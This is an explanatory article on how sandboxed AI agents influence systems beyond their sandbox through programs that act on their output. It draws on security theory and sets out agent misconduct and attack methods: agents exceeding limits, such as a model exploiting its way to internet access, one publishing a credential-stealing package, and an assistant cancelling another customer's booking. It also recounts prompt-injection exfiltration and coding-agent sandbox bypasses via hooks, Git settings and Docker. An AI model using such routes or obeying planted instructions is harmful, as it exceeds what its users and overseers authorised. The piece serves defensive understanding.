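# How AI agents can influence trusted systems without escaping their sandbox

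## What is indirect influence, and how does it differ from escaping a sandbox?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software, not only by writing text. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so companies often run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A sandbox restricts what the agent does, but not what other programs and people do with the agent's work.

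Indirect influence occurs when an agent changes a system it can't access because a program with wider access acts on what the agent writes. Suppose an agent keeps notes for a small office and can do nothing except write in one folder. Every night, a separate program that can edit everybody's calendar reads the notes and makes the changes they mention. If the agent writes that Tuesday's meeting has moved to another room, forty calendars show the new room by morning, even though the agent never acted outside its folder. Here the effect is harmless and useful, but the same arrangement can also carry a mistake or an attack.

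### Agents, tools and workspaces

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text, which other software turns into action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as a web search, a database or a mailbox.

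In their example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The surrounding software sends the model this request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a call to the weather service. The software executes the call, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model, which then calls the spreadsheet tool. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit.

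A sandbox confines the actions in that loop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the model's actions and limit what code it can run and how it can affect the outside world. On a personal computer, the sandbox usually centres on a workspace, the folder or project in which the agent may write. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives two examples. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, can read files and write inside the workspace, but its sandbox blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which exposes almost nothing of the user's real computer except the folder the user picked.

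Anthropic added the Claude Code sandbox partly because users approved roughly 93% of the agent's permission requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%.

### The definition

Indirect influence is an effect outside the sandbox caused by a trusted component acting on something the agent wrote, sent or requested. A trusted component is a program, service or person outside the sandbox with authority the agent lacks. The hand-off is when that component takes in what the agent produced. In the office, the nightly program is the trusted component, and the hand-off happens when it reads the notes.

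Indirect influence does not have to be harmful or intentional. Most of it is the reason for having an agent, since output that nobody used would be worthless. It also does not require a malfunction. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, assumes that all the infrastructure around an agent works as designed and still finds serious risks. For example, a sandboxed agent may be able to start an automated workflow that runs with passwords and permissions the agent does not have.

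The closest published statement of the idea is in Pillar Security's *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026). After studying several coding agents, the security company concluded that the damage an agent can do "includes everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". The host is the computer that runs the sandbox.

### Sandbox escape

In a sandbox escape, the agent breaks through the sandbox's isolation and acts directly outside it. Researchers can test fairly clearly whether this has happened. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) presents a benchmark that places a model in a container, a common kind of lightweight sandbox, inside a virtual machine. A secret piece of text is stored in the virtual machine's files, outside the container. A model that retrieves the secret has escaped the container but is still confined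 to the virtual machine. The researchers plant known weaknesses in the container, and capable models can find and exploit them, according to a review of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

The best-known example came from a test of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reproduces the company's account. A simulated user told the model to get out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access from a machine meant to reach only a few services. According to a footnote in the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, the researcher learned of this from an unexpected email "while eating a sandwich in a park". Anthropic does not count the episode as a full escape from containment because, according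 to *Excerpts and notes*, the model reached neither its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) nor any internal company system.

In an escape, a sandbox rule fails, and an engineer can point to the forbidden file or connection. In the office example, every rule held, and a log of the agent's actions would show only permitted writing. Engineers respond to an escape by fixing the sandbox. That fix would not stop harmful indirect influence, so the operators have to change what the trusted component accepts or what the agent can pass to it.

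Some sandbox designers make this distinction themselves. *Airlock* (2026) describes a sandbox designed to stay secure even if the host's operating system is hostile, but lists "misuse of authorized remote services" among the problems the sandbox does not guarantee against. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, has one boundary with the host and another with all other machines. Indirect influence can cross either boundary, for example when the host opens a file from the workspace or a remote service grants a request.

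The word "escape" has no settled meaning. Cohen and colleagues call their findings escapes, although they say that in almost every case the agent "did not need to break the sandbox directly". Using the word only for direct breaks of the sandbox is more practical, because operators can then tell which repair to make.

### Direct misuse and prompt injection

An agent can also do harm with access that somebody gave it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent with broad write access for installing security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions let it. It doesn't rely on a trusted component's authority, and narrower permissions would have prevented the loss.

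A real case from August 2026 is closer to the boundary between indirect influence and escape. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the assistant removed another customer from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's place. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) considered this a failure of authority, not of containment, because the limits on the agent covered which part of the service it could call but not whose booking it could change.

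This case is better described as direct misuse, although the booking system is a program outside the agent's control and acted on the agent's request. The system let every user cancel any booking, so the agent already had the power it used, even if neither its owner nor the gym wanted it to use that power.

Prompt injection is a separate question. It uses instructions hidden in material an agent reads to steer the agent against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C likens the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a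 program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

Prompt injection can explain why an agent wrote something harmful, but not how that text affected systems outside the sandbox. If hidden text steers the office agent but no program or person reads its notes, the calendars don't change. If the agent simply misreads an email, the nightly program changes the calendars based on its mistaken notes, without any injection.

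### Three sources of risk, one hand-off

Anthropic groups the risks of agents by three sources. The first is user misuse, where the user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. The second is model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. The third is outside attackers, who reach the agent through its tools, files or network, using prompt injection or conventional hacking.

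User error, model error and an attack can all produce the same note, such as "Friday's meetings are cancelled". A hurried user may have dictated it without checking, the model may have misunderstood a message about a public holiday, or a stranger may have hidden the sentence in an invitation that the agent summarised. In each case, the nightly program reads the same words and clears Friday in every calendar.

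In one case, a file in a user's Claude Cowork workspace contained hidden instructions from an outside attacker. The agent followed them and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own online service. The agent could contact only destinations on an allowlist, which had to include that service for the product to work. The system wrongly treated any request to an approved address as safe, regardless of which account it used. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. Its engineers then added a check that allows only requests carrying the session's own credential.

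In another case, the model made the first wrong move. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the instructions said that a Claude model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious software package in a public registry because it reasoned that the registry was part of the simulation. A security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware, installed this one and ran it. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install. The package's hidden code then sent out the company's credentials, which the model used to reach more of the company's systems. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the registry's defences removed it. Anthropic stopped all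 its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of such activity, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers.

The model got out through a route that was already open, so this was not an escape, and the scanner gave it access it did not have. It is less clear whether "misbehaviour" is the right word. The model was instructed to attack as part of the exercise, and Anthropic regards the incident as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, though it also says that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

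The sources can also be hard to tell apart. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work, and in 24 of 25 attempts the agent sent out the credentials the prompt asked for. An attacker wrote the instructions, but the agent received them from its user. Limits on what the agent can reach work without identifying the source. As Anthropic points out, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whoever or whatever caused the attempt.

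### Three hard cases

A person who runs code the agent wrote is a trusted component, and running the code is a hand-off. The definition includes every programmer who accepts a useful suggestion, because it describes how an effect came about, not whether the effect was bad. The person can stop a harmful effect at the hand-off by reading the code carefully, but if they rush, they in effect give the agent full access to the machine. Clicking "allow" on a permission request is different because it expands what the agent itself may do, so any harm that follows is direct misuse.

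Cases where a permitted service has a flaw are harder to classify. For example, a sandbox might let an agent contact only one service, which supplies software packages, and the agent might find a bug that lets it make the service contact other websites. The sandbox has still passed only the traffic its rules allow, and the service has used its own internet connection, which the agent lacked. This fits the definition of indirect influence, even though the agent exploited a bug. If the agent then takes control of the service and acts from there, it has escaped the sandbox.

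Indirect influence is harder to distinguish from escape when such a service is the agent's only route to the network, because the service is then in effect part of the sandbox's boundary. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents exploited flaws in their only network route. Both Anthropic and *SideKernel* call that incident an escape. The word also clearly fits a flaw that Smalley (2026) reported in October in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, because the flaw was in a sandbox's own network filter. Whether a failure counts as an escape depends on the purpose of the component that failed. It is an escape if the component was meant to confine the agent, and the result is indirect influence if the component was meant to serve the agent. A component with both purposes needs the repairs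 for both kinds of failure.

The last case is a chain that starts with permitted use and ends in a break-in. OpenAI's timeline of the same incident runs from a note that an agent left in the package service on 12 May to administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. Each step in such a chain needs its own label. A note passed between two equally restricted agents is not yet indirect influence, because the reader has no authority that the writer lacks. A request that the service carries out with its own access is indirect influence, and taking over an administrator's powers is a break-in. Calling the whole sequence an escape draws attention away from the weeks before the isolation failed.

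### Why the subject has grown

The more authority the systems around an agent have, the more its output can affect. By May 2026, Anthropic was describing agent access sufficient to take down one of its internal services as "routine", though it said it would have rejected the idea outright a year earlier. The company divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access.

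The change reaches well beyond AI companies. OpenClaw, a free assistant that connects to its user's files, email, calendar and online accounts, appeared in November 2025. By May 2026, according to Pirch and colleagues, it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, the main site for sharing software code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but report that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

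Hand-offs can also multiply without anyone deciding that they should. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation sets up an agent to handle purchasing and reviews its permissions only at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions implicitly. An attacker who later compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

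## Why can an agent that obeys its limits still affect systems beyond them?

An agent can obey its limits and still affect other systems because its authority is wider than its permissions. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines a program's permissions as the actions it can take on things it reaches directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including effects that pass through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file, and neither of them has broken a rule.

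The problem is much older than AI agents, and four texts published between 1973 and 1988 worked out most of the theory.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of running somebody else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone except the customer running it. Blocking access to forbidden files doesn't solve this, because the program could still save the data in a file that the program's owner collects later, send the owner a message, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, sending a signal that the owner could read from the changes in speed.

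Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds of channel. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry other information. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, are not meant to carry information at all. Storage channels are places where the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later, so a workspace that other programs read is a storage channel.

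The simplest solution is total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, which says that if a confined program calls a second program, the second must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. Applied to agents, the rule means that an operator must either sandbox each program that uses the agent's work or make sure that program deserves trust.

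Lampson was mainly concerned with programs leaking secrets. He also mentions the danger that a program "may not perform as advertised", but sets it aside because he sees no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. Indirect influence mostly belongs to this second danger, since the harm usually comes from somebody acting on bad output. Lampson took some comfort in the evidence that bad output leaves with the customer, but that evidence is less reassuring when another program acts on the output before anyone looks at it.

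### Biba's two rules

Ken Biba addressed the problem of bad output in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study of integrity for the US Air Force. A system has integrity if it keeps behaving as its makers intended. Secrecy rules can't guarantee this, because a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce bad data without reading anything, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* point out.

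Biba separated direct sabotage from indirect sabotage and compared them to a knife attack and poisoned food. In the indirect kind, the victim takes in the harmful data or code itself. To prevent both, Biba gave every program *s* and every file *o* an integrity level, written il, and set two rules:

- **Reading:** *s* may read *o* only if il(*s*) ≤ il(*o*). A program may use only material at least as trustworthy as itself.
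- **Writing:** *s* may write to *o* only if il(*o*) ≤ il(*s*). A program may change only things no more trustworthy than itself.

A companion rule forbids a program to call on another program of a higher level.

If a program reads a first file and then writes a second, the two rules give il(second file) ≤ il(program) ≤ il(first file). Further programs and files extend this chain in the same direction, so material can never reach a higher level than it started from.

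Suppose a company puts its agent at level 1 and the software it ships to customers at level 3. The agent finds a bug and writes a correct fix, but it can't add the fix to the software because it can't write to a level above its own. A programmer at level 3 can't read the fix because it comes from a lower level. A programmer at level 1 can read it but can't change the software, and adding more intermediaries doesn't help. If the company promotes the agent to level 3, the agent can no longer read anything below that level, including customers' bug reports and public web pages.

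Biba recommended the strict rules but conceded that some users might find them "too cumbersome for practical use". He therefore offered a looser version, the ring policy, which drops the reading rule. Programs still can't write upwards, but a high-level program may read anything and must check its own input. When other programs freely read a sandboxed agent's output, their operators are in effect running the ring policy. Biba warned that this policy gives "no explicit protection against indirect integrity threats".

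### A check that raises the standing of work

David Clark and David Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, started from company accounts rather than military secrets. In a careful business, clerks can't edit the ledger freely. They must use a procedure that records each payment in two places, which keeps the books balanced. Clark and Wilson called this a well-formed transaction. They combined it with separation of duty, so that, for example, the person who orders goods can't also approve the payment.

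Their model also covers outside input, such as a number someone types in. A certified procedure must turn any such input into valid data or reject it. In Biba's terms, this procedure has special permission to read at level 1 and write at level 3. Review and testing play this role for software, and without something like them an agent's fix could never reach a customer.

The safety of the arrangement then depends on the check. A program can verify that a ledger balances by adding up two columns, but there is no equally simple test for whether a change to a large program is harmless, so a reviewer who approves one is vouching for more than they can fully verify.

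A sound check can still fail if someone alters the material after it has been checked. To prevent this, Biba's plan for the protected core of an operating system copied each request into protected memory and validated the copy. A check also fails if the agent can change what the check relies on. If an agent can edit the tests its work must pass, those tests are level-1 files, and passing them is no better evidence than the agent's own assurance.

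### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost billing records. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a protected folder, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the notes over the billing records.

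Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's own folder, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse the protected folder, since some users might have legitimate access to it. A list of sensitive files would need a new entry whenever someone created another sensitive file. The code that wrote the notes was correct at first and became dangerous only when the company gave the compiler its extra permission.

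Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler serving "two masters". It had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to indicate which to use.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority that a program uses without selecting it. They compare it to a door that has no key and opens automatically for anyone allowed through. In practice, this authority consists of the permissions a program has because of where it runs. Goel applies the term to agents on company servers, which can inherit the server's passwords and network connections and pass them to every tool they start. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 tasks in an environment that contained secrets. Without protective measures, the agent accessed the secrets in all ten runs.

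Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file. The user who named the billing file had no capability for it and so could not have given the compiler one.

Capabilities don't prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a study of agents that pass tasks to other agents, tests a capability system and proves that no such system can prevent leaks to a destination that is both approved and visible to outsiders if its monitor ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. The Claude Cowork theft was similar, since the stolen files went to an approved service. Rajani, Garg and Rezk connected Hardy's problem to Biba's in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which gives the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy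 attacks and describes how this freedom relates to the integrity of information flow.

An agent can be on either side of such an attack. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who cannot access the personnel database asks for everyone's salary from an agent that can. If the agent answers, it is the deputy. With indirect influence, the agent usually corresponds to Tymshare's user and the trusted component to the compiler.

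*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a general definition with four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The program that updates the office calendars from an agent's notes meets all four conditions every night, even when it does exactly what everyone wants, so the definition covers useful services as well as attacks. Miller and colleagues avoid this by reserving the term for a deputy that someone has manipulated into using its authority "inappropriately". Whether a use is appropriate depends on what the people in charge intended, which can't be determined from the permissions alone.

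### A worked map

An operator can calculate how far an agent's influence might extend. Take an invented village hall with five components:

| Component | Reads | Can change | Authority it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Hirers' emails, notes | Notes | Writing notes only |
| Booking program | Notes | Timetable | Adding and moving bookings |
| Website program | Timetable | Public website | Publishing in the hall's name |
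| Door controller | Timetable | Door locks | Unlocking the building |
| Caretaker | Public website | Door locks, supply orders | Using the keys and spending money |

The calculation starts with what the agent can change directly, which is only the notes. The next step is to add everything that a reader of the notes can change, and then to repeat this until nothing new appears:

1. The booking program reads the notes, which adds the timetable.
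2. The website program and the door controller read the timetable, which adds the website and the locks.
3. The caretaker reads the website, which adds supply orders and a second route to the locks.

The agent has permission to change one thing and may be able to influence four others.

Miller and Shapiro explain that a calculation from permissions alone can reliably rule out an effect, but otherwise shows only that the effect may be possible. The agent cannot cause a change to the hall's membership records, for example, because none of the five components can change them. To find out whether a possible effect can actually happen, the operator has to look at how the components behave. If the booking program rejects any booking outside the hours of 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., no note from the agent can put a 3 a.m. opening in the timetable.

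*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two separate maps, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where information comes from and where it can go. The hall needs both maps. Nobody gave the agent control of the doors, so the authority map would show no problem, but the information map shows two routes from the notes to the locks.

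To protect the locks, which matter most, the hall's committee could disconnect the door controller from the timetable, but the caretaker would still see the false booking on the website and open the building with a key. The only step shared by every route is the one where the booking program reads the notes. If the committee removed that step, the agent could influence only the notes, but it could no longer help with bookings.

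The committee would do better to add a check at that hand-off. The booking program can hold each change until a member of staff has compared it with the hirer's original email. Staff can't rely on the agent's summary for this, because the agent wrote it and it could contain the same errors. This check catches the agent's mistakes and anything it made up, but not a lie in the email itself.

Tymshare's experience also shows why the committee must redraw the map when the authority of any person or system changes. If the committee later lets the door controller switch off the burglar alarm, every route to that controller becomes a route to the alarm, even though nobody has changed the agent.

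### What is new about agents

Carelessly written programs and dishonest employees caused this kind of harm long before AI agents did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the confused deputy problem is not specific to AI. Surapani and colleagues also consider the security principles well established, and think agents are new in how they combine several difficulties.

Speed is the least distinctive of these, since ordinary programs have always acted faster than people can watch. But an agent can also improvise at that speed, whereas an inventive employee works slowly enough to give colleagues time to notice. This strains any check that a person carries out, as happened when Claude Code's users grew less attentive to its permission requests.

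The growing number of agent tools makes the map harder to draw. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions instead of only fetching information. Many of these tools may have few users, but each one an organisation connects adds a component to its map, and one new link can open several routes.

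A bigger change is that agents are more flexible. An engineer could, with effort, list every situation in which Hardy's compiler wrote a file, but no one can do this for an agent. Pirch and colleagues describe "skills", which are written instructions for doing a task, and observe that the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the model and the surrounding text. In Goel's experiment, the agent used a general command tool in four of ten runs of a task that needed only simple file tools.

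The biggest difference between agents and ordinary software is that untrusted text can give an agent new instructions. A stranger could trick Hardy's compiler into writing to the wrong file, but couldn't give it a new job by leaving it a message in plain English. Pirch and colleagues found that all four popular agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted material in the text the model works from. Goel's agent followed instructions planted in project files in nine of ten runs, but this was a small test of a single, older model in scenarios Goel designed, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents would do the same.

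People also fall for planted messages, so an agent is more like an employee here than a compiler. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers language models especially prone to this, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question whether an instruction comes from someone with the authority to give it.

Biba's study describes a third policy, the low-water mark, that suits this situation. Under it, a program's integrity level falls to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. An agent that has opened a stranger's email would drop to the stranger's integrity level, however well its makers had trained it. Biba thought the policy awkward in practice, because a program could lose the right to finish its work and would regain it only by restarting.

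Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as untrusted from the start, so protections must hold even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. For the village hall, the committee can count on the booking program's fixed opening hours when it works out what might happen, but not on the agent's good behaviour.

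## How do files written inside a sandbox come to act outside it?

A file written inside a sandbox takes effect outside it when a program with wider access opens the file and treats its contents as instructions. Programmers' computers run many such programs. For example, a code editor and its add-ons have the programmer's permissions, and they constantly read a project's files to work out how to display, test and run the code.

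*The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, published by Pillar Security in July 2026, describes seven weaknesses in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen and colleagues found and reproduced them over several months.

### Three layers of a sandbox

Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers:

- what the agent can run
- which files the agent can create or change
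- what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files

Coding agents usually come with rules for running commands and writing files. The typical file rule lets the agent change anything inside the workspace and nothing outside it. These rules cover the first two layers but not the third, which depends on other software, much of it older than AI agents.

### Configuration that works as code

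Besides code, a project folder holds configuration files that record how the project's tools should behave. Some settings are inert, such as a preferred font size. Others contain a command for a tool to run or the location of a program for it to start.

Suppose some volunteers write a newsletter in a shared folder, and a settings file there names the spelling checker to use. Whenever a volunteer opens the newsletter, the word processor starts that checker. The settings file is one line of text, but anyone who can edit it can choose a program that runs on every volunteer's computer. Anyone who can replace the checker itself can do the same.

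Programmers accept this arrangement because a new colleague can open a project and find everything set up. It was also reasonably safe when colleagues wrote the settings and checked each other's changes. Now an agent that can write in the workspace can write the settings too, often without anyone reviewing them.

Four of Pillar's seven findings are of this kind, three of them in Cursor. One involved hooks, which are commands that a program runs automatically at set moments. Cursor accepted hooks in the format of another product, Claude Code, and ran them outside the sandbox without asking the user. An agent that wrote a hook into its workspace could therefore get a command run with the user's full permissions. Cohen (2026) argues in *The hook was already in the workspace* that developers easily overlook such compatibility features because they concentrate on protecting their own product's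 settings.

Cohen suggests that the editor ask users to approve each hook, and show them both the command and the file it came from. That would help only if users read the requests carefully. Cohen's stronger remedy is to run hooks inside the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, which follows Lampson's rule of transitivity.

Another finding concerned an add-on for the programming language Python that runs outside the sandbox. The add-on looks for copies of Python in a project and starts each one to learn its version. The agent could replace a project's copy with a different program, which the add-on would then run.

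Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, found that blocking the agent from writing in folders with the usual names for copies of Python doesn't work, because the add-on identifies a copy by its files, whatever the folder is called. Lisichkin recommends either switching off the automatic search or preventing the agent from creating or changing any of the files that make up a copy.

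Cursor had a similar problem with Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, whose settings can also name programs to run. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes an earlier flaw that let an agent change those settings and so run commands outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5, in February 2026. Pillar reported a related flaw in which Git read its settings from a place that the sandbox's location-based rules didn't cover. Cursor fixed that flaw in version 3.0.0.

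The fourth finding was in Antigravity, where the agent could write a list of tasks that the editor later ran automatically, even in Secure Mode.

For the whole class, Cohen and colleagues recommend treating any workspace file that can start a program as sensitive. The user should explicitly approve each such file that an agent creates or changes, and the programs these files start should run under the agent's own restrictions where possible.

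### Commands judged safe by name

Codex let certain commands run without approval because they seemed harmless. One was a Git command that normally only displays information. Codex allowed it by name, but with some options it can write files or start other programs.

The remedy is to judge the whole command, including its options, the folder it runs in, the settings that apply and its possible side effects. This takes more work than keeping a list of approved command names, since somebody has to understand every option of each one, so a short allowlist is easier to get right than a long one.

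### Lists of forbidden actions

Antigravity's sandbox on Apple computers allowed everything its makers had not specifically forbidden. An operating system has so many ways to start programs and reach files that a list of forbidden actions is never complete. Hardy rejected a list of sensitive files for much the same reason in 1988. An agent makes the gaps more dangerous because it can try one approach after another until something works.

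The remedy is to forbid everything by default and then allow only what the agent needs.

This finding is closer to an escape than to indirect influence, because the component that failed was meant to confine the agent. The same is true of Codex's allowlist. The other five findings involve a hand-off.

### Powerful local services

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI already forbade actions by default on Apple computers, so Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, looked for another way out of their sandboxes and found one through Docker Desktop. This popular program, which runs other software in containers, has a background service that can reach the user's personal files. With network access switched on, an agent in any of the three products could use this service to do what its sandbox blocked it from doing directly.

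Docker's service is a confused deputy here. Stricter rules for the agent's own actions don't help, because the agent's only action is to send a request. The remedy is to block access to powerful local services unless the user's work requires it. If the work does require access, the operator should assume that the agent can do anything the service will do at its request.

### How the vendors responded

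Pillar's summary lists five of the seven findings as fixed:

| Weakness | Product | Class | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran without approval | Cursor | Configuration as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Agent could replace a copy of Python | Cursor | Configuration as code | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Git settings in an unprotected place | Cursor | Configuration as code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
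| Editor ran the agent's task list | Antigravity | Configuration as code | Downgraded as difficult to exploit |
| Git command approved by name | Codex | Command judged by name | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Incomplete list of forbidden actions | Antigravity | Forbidden list | Downgraded as difficult to exploit |
| Docker's service within reach | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Local service | Fixed in Cursor only |

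The Docker finding is less settled than the summary suggests, because the vendors disagreed about how serious it was. According to Lisichkin, Cursor rated it high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational. OpenAI also said Codex's current rules block such services unless the user explicitly allows them. Gemini CLI's team didn't consider it a bug, because the product's documentation already described the risk.

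Entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) support three of the Cursor fixes. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), on the hooks, was published five weeks before Pillar's report and lists a severity of 8.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), on Python, and NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), on Docker, followed in August, each with a severity of 7.7. GitHub supplied all three scores, and NVD had not yet made its own assessment.

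The NVD entry mentions the installation of a second developer tool as a condition for the Docker flaw, while Lisichkin mentions network access. Pillar gave the version numbers of the fixes for the two Git findings but said in July that the public catalogue entries were still to come, so the evidence for those fixes is mainly Pillar's own account.

Press coverage of the patches was less exact. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that three vendors had patched their products, but only three companies own the four products, and the article also reported that Google had not patched Antigravity.

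Pillar has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that tracks which programs pick up the files an agent has written. Its report describes this product. In November 2026 Pillar announced that Vanta, which makes compliance software, would buy it. This is a reason to be cautious about Pillar's broader claims, such as its prediction of "thousands more to come". There is less reason to doubt the individual flaws, since Pillar reports that no vendor denied that the demonstrations worked.

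An earlier academic study, *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions. The researchers examined eight coding agents, whose names they withheld while the vendors worked on fixes, and found 15 security issues. In five agents they could run any command on the user's computer, and in four of these they could also extract files from anywhere on it. Neither required the user to do or approve anything. The attacks used several routes besides configuration files, so the study supports the general concern more than Pillar's classification.

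### Are these flaws difficult to exploit?

Google accepted both of Pillar's Antigravity findings as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because an attacker would first have to deceive the developer, or get the developer to trust a project containing hidden instructions. The model would then have to follow those instructions.

There is evidence that these attacks are hard to carry out. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. The rate rose to 5–6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt. CVELogic estimates the likelihood of exploitation for Cursor's earlier Git flaw at 0.48%, although it rates the flaw's severity as high.

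According to The Next Web, Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned project is exactly the everyday risk these agents introduce. Developers routinely take this kind of risk. Anthropic observes that typical Claude Code users already install software from untrusted sources several times a week.

An attacker can also place the same hidden text where many developers' agents will read it. If 1,000 agents each read it once, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is only an illustration, because the benchmark did not test Antigravity and copies of one model are likely to react alike rather than independently. But an attack that is unlikely to succeed against any particular developer can still be worth an attacker's time.

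Google's objection also applies only to outside attackers. A model could write a harmful task list by mistake, or while looking for a shortcut, without a poisoned project. The objection is a fair reason to fix more urgent flaws first, but a weak reason to leave these two unfixed.

### Settings that took effect before consent

Many coding agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before starting work in it. This question protects the user only if nothing in the folder takes effect until they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a folder's contents take effect sooner.

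In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change, and the project's settings contained a hook with an attacker's command. Claude Code read those settings while starting up, before it asked whether to trust the folder, so the command ran before the developer had agreed to trust it. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed material from the folder too early.

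Two public advisories describe flaws of this type, although Anthropic doesn't say whether they are among its three. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), a bug in the trust question let a project's code run before the user agreed to trust the project. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), a routine check on another developer tool loaded the project's settings and could run code from them. Users with automatic updates received both fixes.

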